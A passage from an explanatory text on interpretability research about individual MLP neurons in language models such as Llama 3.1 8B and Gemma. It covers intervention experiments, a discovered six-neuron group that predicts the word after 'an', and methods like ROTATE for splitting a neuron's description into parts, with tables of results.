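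The agreement result shows that a small set of existing neurons can account for a behaviour, so a researcher doesn't always have to replace neurons with new features first. It doesn't show everything that each neuron responds to. A neuron can be essential for choosing between "is" and "are" and still respond to Korean text or chemical formulas, which never appear in the test sentences.

Arora and colleagues found one neuron with a large effect on its own. They traced how the instruction-following version of Llama answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The automatic description of neuron 8079 in layer 23 was about the word "is" in connection with state capitals. For most of the questions, multiplying this neuron's activation by some value between 0 and 2 changed the most likely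 answer from the capital to the state. So one neuron can matter in a model with nearly half a million neurons, at least for this kind of question.

For the Dallas question alone, 257 neurons passed the threshold for influence. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, but changing those of the "state" group did not. For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model answered with the capitals of other states. Because the researchers chose these neurons partly for their descriptions, the example doesn't show how accurate such descriptions are on average.

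### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons without choosing a task first. They ran ten million texts through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the five neurons in each layer with the most influence on the next token, estimated by activation times gradient. They then searched for neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and tested the resulting groups on another ten million texts.

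One group has six neurons, in six different layers. After the word "an", these neurons raise the probability of words that begin with a vowel. The group passed the researchers' tests on 20,339 texts, of which 99.7% ended in the article "an". To find out how often it matters after "an", they drew 8,000 texts ending in that word, whether or not the group had passed on them, and intervened in the six layers:

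| Intervention | Median change in predictions (KL divergence) | Average change in the probability of the original top word |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Silence all MLP neurons except four that are often influential | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and those four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The four exceptions each ranked among the five most influential neurons in their layer for more than 20% of texts. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. Silencing six random neurons instead barely changed the predictions. Silencing the original six did more damage than silencing nearly all the neurons in their layers, perhaps because the remaining neurons push the model towards words that don't fit after "an".

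Silencing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect. A search that silenced one unit at a time, like the one that found the LSTM's number units, would therefore have missed all six. Testing every group of six would be impractical, since Llama's neurons form about 10³¹ such groups. Shilov and colleagues could find this group only because its members tend to be influential in the same texts.

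The method found thousands of other groups, including a group of nine neurons that help choose between "is" and "are" after "there". But the groups explained the contribution of at least one layer in only 10.3% of the new texts, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. The remaining predictions may depend on many more neurons at once, or on small groups that the search missed.

### Descriptions with several parts

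If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a single sentence will probably describe only some of them. *DUNE* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. The description of a neuron in layer 16 scored 0.93 in an automatic evaluation, although the neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The paper's method divides this neuron into 24 subunits, whose activations show more specific patterns.

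*NeuronScope* (2026) uses a language model to split a description into separate conditions, each of which might activate the neuron. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up to the Llama circuits work, describes what activates a neuron separately from the words that the neuron makes more likely. The distinction matters for the neurons that act after "an", which can reasonably be described either by their input (the word "an") or by their effect (promoting words that begin with a vowel).

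In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) divide a neuron into parts using only its weights. They calculate how strongly the weights match each word in the vocabulary. In neurons known to stand for one concept, a few words usually have very high scores and the rest are close to average. Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions near the neuron's weights with this pattern. After finding one, it sets aside the highest-scoring words and searches again, up to 50 times. Each direction is called a channel and gets its own description.

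To test a description, a language model wrote 40 texts that matched it and 40 that didn't. The description passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher, on average, for the matching texts. The test used 100 random neurons from each of two layers in two models:

| Descriptions based on | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
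| ROTATE channels | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, best version | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

Between 29% and 54% of the ROTATE descriptions therefore failed. Each covers only part of a neuron, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the error rates for GPT-2 XL. In a separate comparison, the fuller description made by combining a neuron's channel descriptions won two to three times as often as one based on the neuron's activations.

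The test is lenient because the neuron only has to respond more strongly to matching texts on average. It can still fail to respond to many of them, or respond to other subjects as well. The random baseline is also well above the 5% expected at this significance level if the descriptions were unrelated to the neurons. A neuron that responds to many things may respond more strongly to one set of texts than another for reasons unrelated to the description, so Avrahamy and colleagues' pass rates are best compared with that baseline rather than with zero.
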